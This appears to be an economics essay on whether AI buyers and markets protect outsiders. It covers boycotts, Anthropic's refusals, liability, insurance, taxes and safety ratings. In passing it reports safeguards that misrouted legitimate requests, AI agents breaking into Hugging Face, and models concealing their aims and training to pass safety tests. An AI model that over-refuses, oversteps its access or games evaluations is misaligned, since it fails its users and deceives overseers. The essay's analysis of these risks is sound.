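The card-payment study found that a 10% increase in the price of an AI model reduced demand by 46%. If the same held for a company that raised its $20 subscription by $2 to pay for better protection of outsiders, the company would lose nearly half its subscribers and about 41% of its subscription revenue. The subscribers in the study had no reason to think a higher price would protect anyone, so the estimate doesn't measure their concern for others. But it shows how many customers the company would have to win over with its concern for outsiders to avoid losing money.

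Anthropic's customers spent an average of $63 in March, compared with $22 for OpenAI's paying customers. But Frommer attributes the difference to expensive plans and charges for extra use, and thinks Anthropic has sold Claude as a tool for making things. The higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that customers are paying for Anthropic's principles.

### Whom the boycotters wanted to protect

Some people may have left ChatGPT to protect themselves, as they would after a data leak, because they feared that the government would read their conversations. But surveillance of the whole country is a shared harm, and one person leaving does little to reduce it. Autonomous weapons mainly endanger people on battlefields, few of whom subscribe to ChatGPT.

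QuitGPT appealed to several of these fears at once. It said the deal was "putting us all at risk of lethal AI," and it recommended assistants it described as better for privacy, according to Euronews (2026). In Zou's survey, people chose between imaginary subscriptions, and their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month for the privacy of keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. Nobody had to pay, so the real figure may be lower.

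The most committed boycotters had even more varied motives. About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in early March, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes conversations with several of them. They worried about surveillance and killer robots, but also about billionaires, the electricity that data centers use, and the government's treatment of Anthropic. One had switched to Gemini, and another feared that AI would kill everyone.

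Switching may not have protected anybody. QuitGPT suggested Gemini, although Google had a Pentagon contract too. It also suggested Claude, which the US military was already using to analyze data for strikes on Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not object to them in principle. Some users may have known all this and still wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing. Others may have enjoyed the warm glow of taking a side without checking what the companies did.

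The protest affected OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company should not have rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Within days, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon for more safeguards. Altman may have worried about employees and politicians as much as customers. Still, a company that fears for its reputation may change course before it loses much revenue, and this influence would not show up in sales figures.

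### Refusals that protect strangers

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its safeguards against misuse sent some requests, including some legitimate ones, to a weaker model. A security engineer who got a poor answer as a result, for instance, was being inconvenienced to help keep the model from criminals. If many such customers had left for a less careful rival, that would be good evidence that they valued strangers' safety less than avoiding the inconvenience.

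The launch doesn't clearly show why customers left, because the US government ordered Anthropic to shut the model down three days later in a dispute over a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Customers who left Anthropic that month may have been annoyed by the refusals, or may just have wanted a model that was available.

The Next Web suggests that the clash with the government helped Claude attract consumers, but the card data in its article end in mid-May, before Fable 5 came out. Its more recent evidence is a surge of interest in Claude courses on the education site DataCamp. People who take these courses are presumably interested in using Claude, but that doesn't show what they thought of its refusals.

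About 92% of the people who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December still seemed to be paying for Claude on June 30, when YipitData's receipts end. This suggests Anthropic's longer-standing customers didn't leave in large numbers, though three weeks may have been too short to tell. YipitData counted some people as subscribers for up to 45 days after their last payment, so someone who cancelled Claude in mid-June could still be among the 92%.

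A story about one company moving its work from Fable 5 to a competitor in June would prove little, because the company might have been planning to switch anyway. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) show in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading models among business customers change often. They also found that a growing number of firms used several models but that most concentrated their use on one, which suggests that firms were trying out alternatives.

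Anthropic's customers do complain loudly when a product gets worse for them. When the performance of its programming tool Claude Code declined for about a month in the spring of 2026, weeks of protest followed. Anthropic eventually blamed its own engineering mistakes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Programmers gained nothing from those mistakes, just as they would gain nothing from an unnecessary refusal. A developer with strict safeguards therefore has a commercial reason to make them precise enough to block criminals without bothering anyone else.

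### When the victims were plainly outsiders

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. They posted many of these images on Musk's social network, X. The victims were third parties harmed by the very images the users wanted, whereas drivers of large pickups don't want to hit pedestrians.

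xAI's first response on X was to restrict image generation to paying subscribers, which made a dangerous feature one of the benefits of paying. A few days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation, so governments probably had more to do with the change than customers did. One very large customer was undeterred. In the middle of the scandal, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would use Grok.

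Many ordinary users stayed too, or joined later. In June, 19.9% of the American AI users in Zou's survey had used Grok in the past month, although it was the main assistant of only 1.8%. About a fifth of Grok's users had a paid plan, and 87% of those paid for it themselves. Without a similar survey from before the scandal, we can't tell whether the scandal reduced the number of Grok users.

Grok's users were also not representative of the public. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which surveyed users before the scandal, found that Grok attracted people who thought other assistants were too restrictive. These people were unlikely to leave over too few restrictions. People who were disgusted by the images but had never used Grok could not show it by canceling.

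When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's ordinary subscribers were not the victims, and they could switch to another assistant as easily as in March. On September 29, OpenAI said its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. The earlier figure of more than 900 million was for ChatGPT alone, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but together they make a mass departure unlikely.

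The user numbers don't rule out a smaller loss of users. If five million people had left OpenAI over the break-in, they would have made up about 0.4% of its users, and new users could easily have hidden the loss. The numbers also don't show whether businesses canceled contracts. A business that canceled might have done so out of concern for Hugging Face, or because it feared that OpenAI's agents would break into its own systems next.

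### Worrying about AI and using it

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026. Yet more people keep using it. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that ChatGPT passed this milestone just as attitudes toward AI were getting worse. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that people are insincere when they answer polls.

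Part of the contrast comes from comparing different people. OpenAI's 1.2 billion users live all over the world, while AP-NORC polled Americans, including some who rarely or never use AI. Some users also have little choice. A fifth of Microsoft Copilot users have a plan that an employer or school pays for, and they may need it for work.

People who freely use AI can still sincerely want its development to slow down. Closing one of 1.2 billion accounts won't noticeably slow it, but a law might. Californians who bought eggs from caged hens and voted to ban them were in a similar position.

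Trust in a company doesn't always decide which product people use. Among users in Zou's survey who ranked both companies' assistants, 59% considered Claude more trustworthy than ChatGPT. But 58% of all users mainly used ChatGPT, and only 7% mainly used Claude. Many of those who mainly used other assistants had never tried Claude, and people who had tried both might trust Claude more but find ChatGPT more useful.

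Giving up AI would also be a large sacrifice compared with the good it would do. A typical user would have to be paid $11.40 to go without chatbots for a month. If that user weighs harm to others at 13% of harm to themselves, the average from laboratory games, quitting makes sense only if their own use does at least $88 of harm to others a month. Someone can be alarmed by the pace of AI and still doubt that their everyday chatbot use does that much harm.

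## Ways to make buyers and sellers count harm to others

The boycott of ChatGPT was mainly a consumer protest, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. Its executives say these customers already reward safety. If so, AI companies would need little outside pressure to be careful.

### Does the market reward safe AI?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Stanford students in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that most businesses "are not looking to have models that are unsafe." She said that because companies want predictable, reliable technology, safety and good business had been completely aligned until recently. In December 2025, she told *Wired* that publishing an AI model's flaws was like a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

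*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. But the executives Kahn interviewed often meant reliability when they talked about safety. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" If it doesn't, the buyer loses money. Kahn also found that Claude was winning customers largely because it was better than its rivals at tasks such as programming.

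Companies that pay for models that resist manipulation, to keep their own secrets safe, also give other people some protection, because those models are less likely to help someone build a biological weapon.

Customers and outsiders had different interests in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. Daniela Amodei said that customers would all love to use the model and that refusing them was "uncomfortable." *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that her brother Dario, the chief executive, later defended holding it back for four months. In February, he had said that Anthropic's safety work made its commercial pressure "even harder" (Fortune, 2026). That work would ease the pressure if customers paid for all of it.

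The crash-test comparison has a similar weakness. The best-known crash tests measure the danger to people inside the car, and carmakers long neglected the separate score for pedestrians. An AI company that reveals how criminals used its model is mostly telling customers about a danger to other people. The Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argues that a company that discloses such misuse risks a lower valuation and more attention from regulators, while competitors that stay silent avoid both. The paper gives no figures, but Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so an event study could now test the claim.

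Critics also dispute whether Anthropic deserves its reputation for safety. In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a coalition accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself has warned could escape human control. Even customers who care about others can't reliably reward the safer company if they can't judge such disputes.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make a broader case for market pressure. They argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can all give companies financial reasons to reduce AI risk. They value an AI investment at

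*E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how much the return could vary, and *λ* here measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a project should earn $10 million, with a *σ* of $4 million and a *λ* of 0.5. The investor would value it at $8 million. An audit that halved the uncertainty would raise the value to $9 million, so the company would pay up to $1 million for it.

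Harm to a stranger doesn't affect a company's expected return unless the company expects to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return normally leaves out externalities, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

A prospectus exists to protect people who might buy the shares, so investors mostly read about risks to themselves. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

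Another objection is that AI is like every other major technology in harming some outsiders. AI developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they already have a reason to avoid one. On this view, the main problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do.

Buyers of ordinary technologies such as cars neglect harm to outsiders, so buyers of AI could do the same even if AI is an ordinary technology. Developers who would be harmed by an AI disaster would still bear only a tiny part of the total harm. Suppose an executive knows that launching a model early would earn them $1 billion and add a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction. Even if they valued their own survival at $10 billion, their expected loss would be only $10 million, so they would launch. This would be a terrible decision for everyone else, because at $10 million per life, the expected loss to eight billion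 people would be $80 trillion.

Uncertainty about the harm affects which remedies can work. A government must estimate the harm in advance to set a tax, while a court can wait to estimate it until someone has been hurt.

### How copyright claims changed AI contracts

If outsiders can sue a company's customers, those customers have a selfish reason to care about harm to outsiders. In 2023, authors and artists were suing AI developers, and businesses feared that they would be sued too if a model's output copied somebody's work. The law firm WSGR suggests that these lawsuits made the game company Valve cautious about games with AI-generated content.

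Software companies responded by offering indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs. Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims and pay any judgments (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). OpenAI introduced a "Copyright Shield," and in December 2023 Anthropic announced an indemnity for business customers, according to the law firm Proskauer.

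Microsoft then had its own reason to prevent copying, since it would pay for the lawsuits. It also refused to cover customers who turned off its content filters or tried to infringe copyright, so even customers who cared nothing about authors had a reason to leave the filters on.

According to the NZ Herald, Google's promise to indemnify customers didn't cover models they had trained further on their own data, while Microsoft's did. An indemnity protects the customer, but authors still have to discover the copying and sue.

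Suing developers directly can have a larger effect. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated libraries of books. Kahn notes that losing in court might have bankrupted the company.

Ordinary users get less protection than businesses. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 AI tools and found that providers did not indemnify ordinary users against copyright claims. Instead, nearly all the terms let the provider demand compensation from users who infringed copyright, even by accident. In theory, this gives users a strong reason to be careful. But users can't respond to a liability they don't know about, and in earlier research they cite, only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

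Copyright owners also have advantages that most victims lack. They can often recognize their own work, whereas a fraud victim may never learn which model the scammer used. American courts can award them up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement without proof of losses. The main AI providers' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, according to tianpan.co's *The AI Indemnification Gap* (2026).

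### Harms too large for one company to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) uses two past disasters as a guide to how large that harm could be. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. An attack on power grids or an AI-designed virus might do even more damage.

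Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its share sale in November was worth about another $81 billion. The combined $212 billion could pay for the damage from another Hurricane Katrina, but only 1.3% of the damage from another pandemic. Victims might also have to compete with suppliers for the money, since Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

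A disaster could cost shareholders the company's entire market value, not just its cash. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Suppose a $5 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. It would save society $16 billion on average but save shareholders only $1.75 billion, so they would rather skip it. If the company were worth ten times as much, they would pay for the precaution. But if a disaster still happened, the victims might get no more compensation, because they can't collect value that has disappeared.

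Friedman proposes making the leading developers share liability for damage that one of them can't pay for. If one company did $500 billion of damage and could pay only $200 billion, its rivals would owe the remaining $300 billion. A formula would divide that bill by how risky each rival was, based on measures such as computing power and revenue. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another and share safety research.

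American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. Each large reactor has $500 million of liability insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The total is around $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Japanese government expects the Fukushima disaster to cost. Sharing liability makes more money available, but a large enough disaster can still cost more than the total.

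A company might also take more risks if it expected rivals to pay. Friedman would usually make them pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, which works like a very large deductible. The formula may be harder to get right, because computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Rivals would also need to see one another's secret research to monitor it properly. Friedman acknowledges that the arrangement depends on courts finding developers liable.

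### New liability laws

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that a product was defective and hurt them, but they don't have to prove negligence. Bystanders as well as buyers can claim compensation. When an AI system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Companies can't use their terms and conditions to escape this liability.

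The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted scam would have to rely on other laws. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital couldn't claim for its locked patient records, although a patient injured as a result might. A criminal's involvement doesn't excuse the manufacturer if a defect also contributed to the harm, but courts have yet to decide when weak safeguards against misuse make a model defective.

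In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That could cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, but it might not cover misuse, because a model that writes a scam for a criminal is doing what its user intended.

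Making developers pay for harm to others could also influence buyers. A careless company that expected more claims would have to charge more or accept lower profits, so a safer competitor's service could become cheaper, as with a Pigovian tax.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can make a company careless, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. But insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

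Trout sees little room for insurers to improve safety when accidents are small or hurt a company's own customers, because the market already punishes carelessness. Insurers could help more with catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent these and managers are especially likely to underestimate them.

Insurers have changed their customers' behavior in other industries. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas who installed new roofs and made other improvements after their premiums rose. Premiums for AI catastrophes would be harder to estimate, because insurers have long records of storm damage but no past AI catastrophes to draw on.

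Some insurers are instead declining to cover AI risks. The organization that writes standard American insurance forms introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies from 2026, according to the law firm Honigman. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an exclusion that removes AI claims from several kinds of professional and management liability cover, according to stateofai.pages.dev's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*.

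An insurer that won't pay for AI accidents has no reason to inspect a company's AI. Losing coverage could make a company more careful, since it would have to pay for its own accidents, but its victims might get less compensation. Honigman warns that a supplier may also lack the insurance to fund the indemnities it has promised its customers.

Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer that they own together, because competing insurers might underprice the risk to win customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might benefit from such a rule, but the company did not fund the research.

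Investors could provide more money to cover damage through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how these bonds could work for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and a developer would pay them a high annual return. If a specified disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Developers with better safety ratings would pay a lower return, so a good rating could save them money even if customers ignored it.

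The contract would have to specify which events trigger a payment. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to too many resources without permission, would be faster, but the event might not do much harm. The fund could also pay when losses across the industry passed a certain total, but careful developers would share the cost of careless developers' mistakes.

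AI Frontiers estimates that five developers might each pay $10 million a year at first. At annual returns of 10% to 14%, their combined $50 million a year would attract $350 million to $500 million from investors, at most 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

A discount on such a small bond would have little effect on how carefully a large developer trains its models. If the safest company paid 10% a year on $100 million of coverage and the riskiest paid 14%, the difference would be $4 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $4 million every half hour. The bonds would need to be far larger to change that developer's behavior.

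### Taxing a harm nobody can measure

A Pigovian tax can make even selfish buyers choose as if they bore the harm, but the government has to know how much harm each product does. Sweden managed this for nitrogen oxides, a kind of air pollution. Since 1992, it has charged large power and heating plants for every kilogram they emit and returned the revenue to them in proportion to the energy they produce. Plants that emit less than average per unit of energy therefore gain money, while dirtier ones lose it. Emissions per unit of energy fell by roughly 40% in the 1990s. Sweden left out small plants at first, partly because measuring equipment was too expensive for them.

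No sensor can measure an AI model's misuse or its contribution to a catastrophe the way one measures pollution from a chimney, so a tax on these harms would have to rely on estimates. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%. Dario Amodei puts the risk between 10% and 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. If the tax were proportional to the risk, using Hinton's estimate would make it more than ten times as high as using the survey median. These estimates also describe AI as a whole, while the tax would need a figure for each model.

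Governments could tax something easier to measure, such as computing power, but a careful developer and a reckless one may use the same amount. In the example of the two AI services, one did $200 of harm a year and the other $50. A tax of $125 on both would discourage people from using AI, but it wouldn't make the safer service more attractive relative to its rival.

A tax could work better for small, frequent harms that somebody can count. If investigators could trace scam messages to particular models, for example, a government could charge the developers for each message. Developers might respond by making the messages harder to trace, so the tax could need independent investigators.

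### Minimum standards and approval before release

Unlike a label, a minimum standard takes harmful products off the market, so it works even if no buyer cares about strangers. It also prevents careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Friedman describes developers who would all prefer to slow down but don't trust their rivals to do the same. A common rule would solve part of this problem, but only for companies the government can regulate.

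Standards are easiest to write for known dangers, such as default passwords. For new dangers, a government can require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require this for advanced models in the United States, according to Transformer.

Approval can fail if the regulator depends on the company for information. In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing had not fully explained how a new flight-control system worked. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

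AI regulators would have the same problem, and the models themselves could also mislead them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. The company said this might make it harder to measure how well the models follow its intentions.

Requiring approval also delays the benefits of new models. Suppose approval takes two months and a typical new model does $5 billion worth of good a month, so each review costs society $10 billion. If reviews prevent a disaster in one case out of 100, the delay is worthwhile only if the average disaster would cost more than $1 trillion. This favors quick checks for most models and long reviews for those that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

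Regulators also have to decide which models need a review. Friedman points out that a rule covering only models above a certain size can miss smaller ones that later become just as dangerous. A large company can also afford a review more easily than a small competitor can, even if the competitor's product is safer.

### Governments as customers

A government has more reason than an individual to pay for protection from a shared harm. In the earlier example, choosing the riskier AI subscription cost the world an expected $80,000, of which the subscriber bore only a thousandth of a cent. The United States has about 340 million of the world's eight billion people, so if its government counted all its citizens' losses, it would count about $3,400 of the total.

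Governments can also buy safety features before most consumers want them. In the mid-1980s, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, which were then rare. The order guaranteed Ford a market for the technology. However, the airbags mainly protected the government's own employees rather than third parties.

To protect third parties, a government would have to set conditions for everything its supplier sells, because stronger safeguards on an agency's own copy of a model would not stop criminals from misusing the public version. The agency could buy only from developers whose public models had passed an independent test of resistance to misuse. This would work best when the contract was large enough that the developer would rather improve all its models than lose the contract.

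Sometimes the government wants what endangers other people, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. After the company refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk." Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

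The Pentagon's position is defensible, since elected governments arguably have a better claim than companies to decide how an army fights. But its purchasing power discouraged limits that might have protected outsiders. People on foreign battlefields can't vote in American elections, and a military agency may care more about defeating an enemy than about their safety. A government represents victims best when the victims are its own voters and the purchasing agency has no use for the dangerous feature.

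### Ratings that work when buyers don't care

A single rating can combine protection for outsiders with something buyers want for themselves, as Euro NCAP's overall score did for cars. An AI rating could combine reliability, data protection and resistance to misuse. It would need a minimum score in each category, so that a reliable model that is easy to misuse couldn't earn five stars.

Combining the scores may work less well for AI than for cars. Car buyers rely on star ratings because they can't crash-test cars themselves, but a business can try several AI models on its own work and see which makes the fewest mistakes. It might then ignore a combined rating that marked down a reliable model for misuse. The rating would be more persuasive if it covered risks that buyers fear but can't easily test, such as leaks or attacks by skilled hackers.

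The rater should still publish the separate scores. An insurer that covers catastrophes needs to know how well a model resists misuse, not how often it makes arithmetic errors. The separate scores would also help the minority of customers willing to pay to protect strangers.

London goes further and uses a rating to decide which trucks may enter the city. Transport for London gives heavy trucks up to five stars for how much of the street the driver can see directly from the cab. Since 2021, trucks over 12 metric tons have needed at least one star, or extra safety equipment, to get a permit to drive in most of London, and the minimum rose to three stars in October 2024. The rating mainly protects cyclists and pedestrians, but trucking companies have a selfish reason to care about it, because they can't serve customers in London without the permit.

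According to Transport for London, fatal collisions in which the driver's poor view played a part fell from 12 in 2018 to 6 in 2023. The numbers are small, and the pandemic changed traffic during those years, so the rule may not account for the whole drop.

Cloud companies and app stores could set a similar threshold for AI models, or governments could require one. Starting with a low threshold and raising it as developers improved would be less disruptive than demanding a perfect score at once. Models that anyone can download and run would be harder to exclude than trucks are from a city's streets, because people can use them without going through a cloud company or app store.

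A threshold would also give developers a strong reason to train their models for the test. A model might learn to refuse the testers' exact questions about biological weapons but still answer reworded versions. Testers could keep some questions secret, replace them often and check how the model behaves after its release. They would also need the power to lower the model's score, so that its developer could lose access to the market if the safeguards stopped working.
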